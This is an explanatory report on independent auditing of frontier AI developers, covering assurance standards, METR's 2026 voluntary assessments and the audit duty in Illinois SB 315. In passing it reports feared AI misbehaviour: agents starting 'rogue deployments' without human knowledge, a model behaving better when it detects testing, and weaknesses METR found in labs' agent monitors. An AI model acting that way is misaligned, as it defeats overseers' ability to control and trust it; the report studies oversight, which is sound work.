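# Mandatory AI audits and voluntary external assessments: what independent auditors can and cannot verify

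## What an AI audit is and what kinds of claim it checks

An AI audit is an examination of an AI company, or of something it has built, by people who do not work for it. The auditors compare their findings with written requirements and sign a conclusion. Most of the current interest is in frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Several of them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have published policies, usually called frontier AI frameworks, on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. An outsider can check whether a company follows its framework. Some developers have chosen to let outsiders examine them, and Illinois law requires an outside audit of the largest ones.

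Outside auditors are needed because the public cannot check developers' claims itself. Much of the relevant information is confidential, and some of it should stay that way. A full description of a safeguard helps people get round it, and developers already withhold details of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Without outside auditors, developers are left to check their own work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a problem because the company deciding whether a model is too risky to release is also trying to release it before its competitors release theirs. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about manufacturers that certify too much of their own work. Several of its authors work at organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more auditing, but the conflict of interest they describe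 is real. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders bring a wider range of expertise, but warns that tests which reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure are still very hard to build.

The auditor examines private material and gives the public a conclusion without the material. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls this "evidence-laundering", though not as an insult. Buck's test is whether the conclusion relied on facts that the report leaves out. If it did, the reader is trusting the auditor instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the auditor deserves that trust.

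### Who is involved

Much of the vocabulary of AI auditing comes from accountancy. The main international standard for checking things other than past financial accounts is ISAE 3000, available as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). Every engagement under it has at least three parties: the company responsible for what is being examined, the auditor, and the people who will rely on the report. For a frontier developer, those people might be a regulator, an insurer, a business customer or the public.

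The readers' needs determine which errors count as serious. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, advises auditors who cannot identify their readers in advance to take the job only if they can identify a typical reader. Otherwise they may not be able to tell whether they are applying the right requirements. This advice is hard to apply to a safety report on a developer's website, because an insurer and a worried parent want quite different things from it. The company or the readers can hire the auditor, or they can do so together.

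ISO, the international federation of standards bodies, classifies audits by who conducts them. In its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a first-party audit is one that an organisation conducts on itself. A second-party audit comes from someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer checking a supplier. A third-party audit comes from an independent body. ISO puts audits required by statute in this last group, along with certification, whereas *Learn the Basics*, an archived guide from the US standards agency NIST, treats government as a fourth kind of assessor with its own role.

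A third-party audit can also have little independence. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) treats independence as a matter of degree that depends on who chooses the systems to examine, who decides what questions the assessor may ask, and who controls whether the findings are made public. An outside firm can have very little say in any of these decisions.

### Audit, assessment, evaluation, certification, inspection

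Bogen complains that people in the field often use auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), evaluation and assurance as interchangeable terms. The distinctions between them are still useful.

Assessment is the broadest term. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures something about a model or company, or confirms a specific claim, and the Center for Democracy & Technology likewise uses "third-party assessment" as an umbrella term. A model evaluation is narrower. It tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as how much it helps with hacking. It need not set a pass mark or examine the company behind the model.

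ISO defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging how far a set of requirements is met. An evaluation can supply part of that evidence, but a test score alone is not an audit, because an audit must compare the evidence with requirements.

Certification is an outside body's formal statement that a product, process, system or person meets specified requirements. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) gives the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 as an example of a standard with certification programmes. In accreditation, another body vouches for the certifier's competence and impartiality. A statement of conformity, such as a certificate, does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee, according to a note in the standard definition that Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces. Government inspectors get their powers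 from public law, whereas a hired auditor may have only those the contract grants.

The same assessment can be labelled in different ways. METR, a group that tests frontier models, reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, a proposed scale for how far one can rely on an audit. An accountant would first ask which written requirements METR had applied. Buck calls the review "evidence analysis", in which the reviewer weighs facts that mostly come from the company, and contrasts it with "fact generation", in which an outsider produces new facts by testing a model or trying to break into a network. Since the two require such different skills, Buck finds it odd that so many papers on AI auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, conflate them.

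Accountants have long grouped two kinds of assurance work together. ISAE 3000 covers "attestation" engagements, in which the company or someone else does the measuring and the auditor checks the result, and "direct" engagements, in which the auditor does the measuring. Readers need to know which kind the auditor carried out.

### Criteria, evidence and materiality

The written requirements are the audit's criteria. They can come from a law or an industry standard, and ISO also allows an organisation's own policies. An auditor can therefore assess a developer against its own framework where no law specifies what the framework must contain, but the developer can also make the audit easier by promising less.

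Under ISAE 3000, requirements can serve as audit criteria only if they are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliability, the hardest of these to meet for AI, means that different auditors applying the same criteria in similar circumstances should get reasonably consistent results. "The model must be safe" fails this test, and the standard explicitly rules out vague descriptions of expectations. If suitable criteria exist for only part of a subject, the auditor can examine that part alone, and may have to warn readers that the report does not cover the rest.

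Evidence is whatever the auditor uses to reach the conclusion. It can come from reading records, watching a procedure, interviewing staff, repeating a calculation or running a test. Auditors consider both the quantity and the quality of evidence, since many pages of marketing material may be less useful than one server log. They generally work from samples because their time and money are limited. Some evidence may also be missing, for example because the auditor arrived too late or the company deletes its records after ninety days. According to ISAE 3000, evidence usually supports a conclusion without proving it.

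An error or omission is material if one could reasonably expect it to change a decision that readers make based on the information. ISAE 3000 gives the example of an organisation that complies with nine provisions of a law and breaks the tenth. There is no formula for deciding whether it has complied with the law, so the auditor has to judge how important the tenth provision is and how it relates to the other nine.

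### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors give one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, they gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then state directly that, in their opinion, the company complied. For limited assurance, they do less work, accept more risk, and state only that, based on the work they did, nothing came to their attention that made them believe the company's statement was materially wrong.

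An internal control is a company procedure meant to make people follow a rule, such as a required sign-off. For reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000, the auditor has to evaluate the design of the relevant controls and confirm that the company has put them in place, by doing more than asking the staff responsible. For limited assurance, the auditor may rely mostly on asking questions, examine fewer items, and perhaps test no controls. The level of limited assurance can range from slightly more than trivial to just short of reasonable assurance, so the report has to summarise what the auditor did.

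Criteria that are too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance, the lower grade. An auditor who set out to give reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance just because they could not get the evidence. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because auditors sample, controls have limits and people make judgement calls.

### Three promises from an invented developer

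Suppose that a frontier developer called Northmoor, which does not exist, publishes a framework with these three promises in it:

1. A named officer signs a risk review before every release.
2. The safeguards refuse at least 99% of requests in a defined harmful class.
3. The company's risk thresholds are strict enough.

A risk threshold is a point at which Northmoor has said it will add protections or hold a model back. The three claims are of different kinds, and an auditor would need different evidence for each, even though all three could appear on the same page of the framework in the same confident tone.

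The promise about the officer is a claim about process, meaning what people inside the company do. The evidence is mostly in files. An auditor would get a list of the year's releases, draw a sample, and look for a review with the right signature and a date before the launch. The auditor should also check the list itself, ideally against deployment logs that weren't prepared for the audit, because a release missing from the list can't turn up in the sample. The auditor also needs to settle whether "release" covers a new version that only Northmoor's own staff use, or a change to the filters around an old model. If one of forty releases has no signature, the materiality of that gap depends partly on whether the release was a minor patch or the flagship. When an auditor concludes that a company has the procedures it describes and follows them, the result is a process attestation. However, an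 officer could keep this promise by signing every review without reading it.

The 99% figure is a claim about outcome, so a signature is no evidence for it. Somebody has to send the system requests from the harmful class and count the refusals. Either the auditor does this outcome testing, or Northmoor does it and the auditor repeats enough of the work to trust the result. The result may depend heavily on how the class is defined. Requests for help with a nerve agent might arrive in plain English, in another language, disguised as fiction, or in harmless-looking pieces spread over several conversations, and the refusal rate could be very different for each. The system tested also has to be the one that customers use. Brundage and colleagues describe "configuration drift", where a company relaxes a filter or switches on a new tool after the test, so the old result no longer applies to the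 product.

The promise about thresholds is a claim about adequacy, which means that the policy would keep the risk acceptable if Northmoor followed it exactly. Counting refusals more carefully can show whether Northmoor met its 99% target, but not what the target should have been. If people send the model 100,000 requests in the harmful class in a year, it can answer 1,000 of them and Northmoor will still meet the target. That may be fine if the requests are for insults, but even one answer could be too many if they are for working instructions to make a pathogen.

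Evidence on adequacy would have to include who might misuse the model and how, expert judgement on how much the model would help them, and a view on what level of risk people should have to accept. The last of these is not a technical finding. Much of the rest concerns the future, where, under ISAE 3000, auditors should expect less objective evidence. Buck similarly argues that assessments of whether a developer is on track to handle later risks rest on much more contentious assumptions than assessments of risk today. The criteria are also a problem. "Strict enough" is the sort of vague expectation that the accounting standard excludes, so before any evidence is gathered, somebody would have to write down what the thresholds should be strict enough for, and it is not obvious who that should be.

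Real policies rarely present their claims as a numbered list. Northmoor might instead have written that it releases a model only after its review board has confirmed that the safeguards are adequate. That sentence contains a process claim, that the board met and confirmed the safeguards were adequate, and an adequacy claim, that the board was right. An auditor could sign a conclusion about the first without examining the second, and a hurried reader would probably not notice.

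## How voluntary external assessments work and what they have found

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let the same group of outsiders examine their most capable internal models. In voluntary assessments like these, the company has no legal duty to take part and negotiates the terms.

The outsiders came from METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage and has done most of the well-documented voluntary assessments. METR is funded mostly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a lot of free model access from the companies. It also publishes the terms of its assessments, so readers can often tell that a company withheld something, though not what it was.

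### From invitation to publication

An outside assessor needs the developer's consent to test a model that only the company's own staff can use, or to examine the company's records. Testing a model that is already public doesn't require this consent. Of the fifteen model evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR carried out twelve in partnership with a developer. The other three cover Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, whose developers did not take part.

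With help from lawyers, the two sides then negotiate the scope (which model, document or claim the assessor will look at), the assessor's access, and who may publish what. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring and negotiating the agreements for the four-company exercise.

The later steps are easiest to follow in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's risk reports are long public documents that present the company's argument for how dangerous its models are. METR agreed to review one section of the February 2026 report, on whether AI could take over research and development. It did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons.

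Work began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement with some of the evidence behind the report. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and sent a draft of the review on 14 April.

Anthropic then checked the review before publication, because the two had signed a nondisclosure agreement. It could remove sensitive information, although METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic could also veto the whole review. METR attributed this to the process still being a pilot, and wrote that it wanted future company checks to cover only redactions. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR published the review on 8 May, nine weeks after it started.

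METR published two reviews. One judges the report as it stood on 27 April, and the other takes into account the changes METR expected Anthropic to make in response. METR recommends reading the first. That seems to me a good general rule for such drafts, because otherwise a company that fixes its mistakes during the review could be judged only on the corrected version.

### What an outside assessor is for

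The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, describes three purposes for these assessments in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessor can rerun a test, usually one with a surprising result or a score close to a danger threshold. This sometimes reveals a mistake in the original run, or shows that the model's score changes with slight rewording of the prompt. To rerun a test, the assessor needs nearly the same model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which developers may not want to share.

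The assessor can also ask whether the test measures the right thing. A quiz on pathogens may show that a model knows microbiology without showing that it could help someone build a weapon. Or the assessor can check the developer's argument from the test results to the release decision for weak steps and unstated assumptions. The Forum calls this a holistic review, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are mostly of this type.

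To assess robustness, the assessor chooses its own methods and tests whether the safety claim still holds up. This includes attacking the safeguards as a criminal might. In supplementation, the developer hires or borrows outside staff because it lacks a specialist or is short of people during a busy testing period. The Frontier Model Forum says that this third kind of work is less about evaluating safety claims, so a developer that reports "external testing" may be describing work that was never meant to check its own conclusions.

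The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, with robustness work added as the model gets closer to one. It lets developers decide when assessments happen and how deep they go, and an assessor can serve all three purposes without publishing anything. The Forum also concedes that few organisations can do this work well, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

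### Government testers

Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, also test frontier models by agreement with their developers. They have an advantage in areas such as weapons, where the relevant knowledge may be classified and the developer may have neither the data nor the experts. AISI also partners with and funds METR, a nonprofit tester, so government and nonprofit testing are not entirely separate.

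In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. It also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After seeing this happen to a competitor, a developer may not feel very free to refuse a voluntary test.

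The public learns little from the arrangement. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

### The four-company report

The exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report covers companies and their internal use of AI, whereas most earlier assessments covered a single model around its release. METR was worried about a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

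Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw text of their reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources, and used the evidence to assess whether agents could do harm (means), whether they might try (motive), and whether the safeguards would let them succeed (opportunity).

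METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become harder to shut down within months, and tentatively planned another round of assessment for late 2026.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved the non-public information that METR could use, and METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve the public report. As a courtesy, METR showed all four a draft a week before publication, and it made small edits in response. This gave METR more editorial freedom than its earlier arrangements, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval.

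The companies still had a lot of control. Each could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR told readers about a redaction only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting detail was removed without any note. A company could also withdraw for any reason before approving the use of its information, and METR would not tell anyone.

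This last term causes readers the most difficulty. If a company dislikes its private report and drops out, the public report covers only the companies that stayed, and the company with the most to hide looks the same as one that never took part. There is no sign that this happened in 2026, but a reader couldn't have detected it from the list of participants. A regulator trying to use such reports to find the worst performer would have the same problem.

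METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had influenced the terms and some of its judgement calls. I think the report's main conclusion is fairly informative about the state of the industry in March 2026 but nearly useless for ranking the companies, which METR deliberately avoided.

### The sixteen-person survey

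In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's usual tests were no help because the model already scored near the top of them, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

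The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR considered this a significant problem because the answers were compatible with anything from no risk to nearly even odds.

Five of the sixteen participants had at first given a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic was expected to correct this, and METR dropped the point from its updated review. METR also noted that staff might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation, though it saw no reason to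 think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

METR also objected that even an accurate answer to the survey question would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had tried to show that AI could not fully automate its research. But AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction, and much of the danger Anthropic described would come from that speed.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had been limited to Anthropic's evidence.

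In its earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) likewise agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It called several of the supporting claims weak and worried that Opus 4.6 might behave better when it realised it was being tested. METR again said it would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident.

Months of public use provide reasonable evidence about a model that is already out, but they can't help a company decide whether to release the next one, because such evidence accumulates only after release. The May review therefore gives some reassurance about Opus 4.6 and rather less about Anthropic's method for judging its successors.

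### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR returned to the same subject later in the year with much better access. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and on 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This time METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on better AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (units of model use), which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed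 their work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true one were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of an index created by the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested two explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

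METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is close to METR's central estimate, but AP omitted that the estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far scores on such tasks carry over to messier real work.

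Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the material could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items.

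This is what Buck called "evidence-laundering", and METR says that its conclusions rely on facts it had to leave out. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a recipe for faster AI research would be valuable to its competitors and arguably bad for everyone else. Outsiders can check the benchmark analysis, which by itself is compatible with a speed-up of 1.1, but not whether the redactions went further than Anthropic's reason required.

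### The public report and the private one

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. METR had read both the public version and a private one.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative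 than "less than two".

Because 1.97 is less than two, an auditor who only compared the public sentence with the private number would have found no error. But a reader would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean there was some distance still to go, and the private estimate suggested hardly any. This is a question of materiality, in the accounting sense described in the previous section, and it took someone with both documents to notice it.

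METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and wrote that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

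On 10 November, five days after the two METR publications, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It did so in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. Anthropic said it based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

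So Anthropic accepted the label but not METR's point, which was about models that already existed in July. The difference matters when judging whether the August report was accurate when Anthropic published it. Most of the evidence that could settle that question is redacted.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic had already promised outside evaluators more access in September 2026, when its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay called for the industry to slow the improvement of its models. A slowdown that nobody can verify gives competitors little reassurance, so Amodei also proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished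 models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to start providing this access immediately.

The essay also argues that longer safety reports would not be enough. Anthropic's reports already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singles out.

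Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). It said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. It also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

Anthropic published the terms for METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff got company laptops, desks and access to internal tools, and Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments. Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Anthropic gave up its veto and may demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details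 of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms are much better than METR's previous ones. They don't resolve the objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) that METR is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Much also depends on how the company interprets its narrow categories, since "details of model architecture" could cover a few items or many.

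### What voluntary terms allow, and what they leave to the company

The terms of METR's work in 2026 varied a great deal, even with a single company:

| Work | What METR had to go on | What the company could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February report, published in May | The report, a private supplement, correspondence | Veto or redact | No redactions |
| Four-company report | Internal models, private information | Leave silently, redact or anonymise; no approval of the final report | Removed some supporting detail |
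| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, published in October | One internal document | Veto or redact | No redactions |
| Acceleration assessment, published in November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact any non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence |
| Embedded team, terms announced in October | Access like an employee's | Redact within set categories; no veto | Too early to tell |

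Anthropic redacted nothing in the two reviews over which it had the strongest rights. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review published in October "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. A company has little reason to redact a review that contains few of its secrets. The deeper the assessors got, the less of their evidence reached the public, so a "no redactions" statement is a poor guide to how much an assessment found.

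The main advantage of voluntary access is still its depth. Adding internal models to the public ones raised the estimated speed-up in progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, it also made it hard to argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old rate, a view that public models alone could support. Testing from outside could not have produced the data on internal models.

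Voluntary arrangements can also change faster than legislation usually does. In April Anthropic could veto a METR review, but by mid-October it had given up that right for the embedded team. METR staff have also been able to spend weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and they found new weaknesses at both companies.

Voluntary assessors can use judgement where there are no agreed criteria. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make standard claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk. An auditor tied to written requirements might have had no basis for commenting on the sixteen-person survey, as long as Anthropic had promised a survey and held one. METR could say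 that the question was badly designed but the conclusion was probably right. The drawback of relying on judgement is that another expert, given the same documents, might have reached a different view.

The company decides whether an assessment happens at all. METR's list of model evaluations includes no model from Google or Meta, although both took part in the four-company exercise. The company also has a say in what the assessors examine. Midway through the acceleration assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the matter, so there is no reason to suspect that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But the public still has only the company's word for how it divides its computing power, which is something safety-minded companies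 like to make claims about.

The company also chooses the timing. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release, according to METR's *Updates*, but its reviews of the reports on Opus 4.6 appeared when customers were already using the model. The reviews came too late to delay the launch, though they could still improve the next report.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the new access as permanent, but it lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to. Amodei seems to recognize this problem, as his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, these include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators with employee-like access.

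## Laws that require or organise outside audits

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, before Amodei set out principles for legislation. It was the first US state law to require third-party audits of large frontier developers, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it. California followed in September with two laws that organise the auditing trade but don't require any AI developer to hire an auditor. Bills in New York and Congress would make audits compulsory. Under the European Union's system, most of the companies covered check themselves.

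### Who must hire an auditor in Illinois

The audit duty in Section 10(d) of Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to large frontier developers. A frontier developer is one that trains, or starts training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

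The revenue test covers the whole corporate group, so a small lab's own low revenue doesn't exempt it if a large company owns it. Under the computing test, a developer whose models all fell below the threshold would not have to get an audit, however capable those models were.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large company must retain an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

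The Illinois duty to have a frontier AI framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who began work that day would find no record of compliance with it. Other duties in Section 10, including the duty to publish a transparency report with each new model, have no separate start date and apply from 2027. The first auditors could examine a year of compliance with those duties. The Act doesn't set the period an audit must cover or a deadline for finishing it, so a company that retained an auditor in January and received the report in December would seem to have complied.

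### What the Illinois audit covers

The auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. Many summaries describe a broader audit. The law firm Cooley, for example, writes in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that the auditor evaluates whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act as a whole.

Section 10 contains most of the safety duties. The company must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks from its own internal use of its models. It must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The transparency report for each new or substantially modified model must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material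 risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework. This ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

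Two important duties are outside Section 10. Section 15 gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Section 20 protects whistleblowers and requires an anonymous internal channel for their reports. A company could miss the 72-hour deadline or punish a whistleblower and still get a clean audit report.

In practice the gap may be a little smaller, because one of the ten framework topics is how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and Section 10 requires the company to "write, implement, comply with" its framework. If a company commits in its framework to reporting incidents to the state within 72 hours, the auditor can check whether it did.

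The words "comply with" bring every commitment in the framework into the audit. Northmoor, the invented developer, committed to signed risk reviews, a 99% refusal rate and "strict enough" thresholds. An Illinois auditor would clearly check the signed reviews. The auditor would also check the refusal rate, which may require some outcome testing.

Section 10 requires Northmoor to describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds, but does not require the thresholds to be good ones. It also requires Northmoor to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. An auditor can check that this review took place, but no clause requires the auditor to decide whether the reviewers were right.

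### "Substantially complied"

The auditor has to report whether the company has "substantially complied", a phrase the Act doesn't define. Lawyers generally use it for compliance that achieves the main purpose of a rule despite minor faults. Northmoor left one review in forty unsigned and would probably still count as substantially compliant, unless that review was for the flagship.

The auditor must also describe any "material deviations" from Section 10. The Act does not prevent a report from describing a material deviation and still concluding that the company substantially complied, so someone who reads only the overall conclusion could miss the deviation.

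The Act also doesn't specify whether audits must provide reasonable or limited assurance, so two Illinois reports could contain the same sentence about substantial compliance after very different amounts of work. The requirement for a "detailed assessment" of internal controls favours reasonable assurance, the more thorough kind, since it's hard to assess a control in detail without checking whether anybody uses it.

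### Who can do the Illinois audit

The company chooses its own auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. This allows an accountancy firm to bring in specialists instead of training its own. The Act doesn't expressly require those specialists to work on the audit, although a firm that left them out might struggle to show its competence.

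Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there are not yet any settled standards for auditing frontier developers.

Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. An auditor who owned shares in the company would clearly break this rule. It's less clear whether an auditor that also earned large consulting fees from the company would, because the Act doesn't define "financial interest". The company can pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the results.

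The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The company may impose security rules, such as banning note-taking or requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises. A company and its auditor could easily disagree about whether the Act's term "materials" includes access to an unreleased model.

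### The report and who gets to read it

The auditor's report must include seven things:

1. whether the company has substantially complied with Section 10
2. any material deviations, with an explanation of each, the rationale for it and any recommendations
3. a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has put senior people in charge and given them real authority
4. the names of the people who worked on the audit
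5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
6. the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The sixth item should let readers tell a review of policy documents from a more thorough investigation. No separate rule requires a list of what the auditor asked for and didn't get, which is often the more useful information.

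Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The company may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

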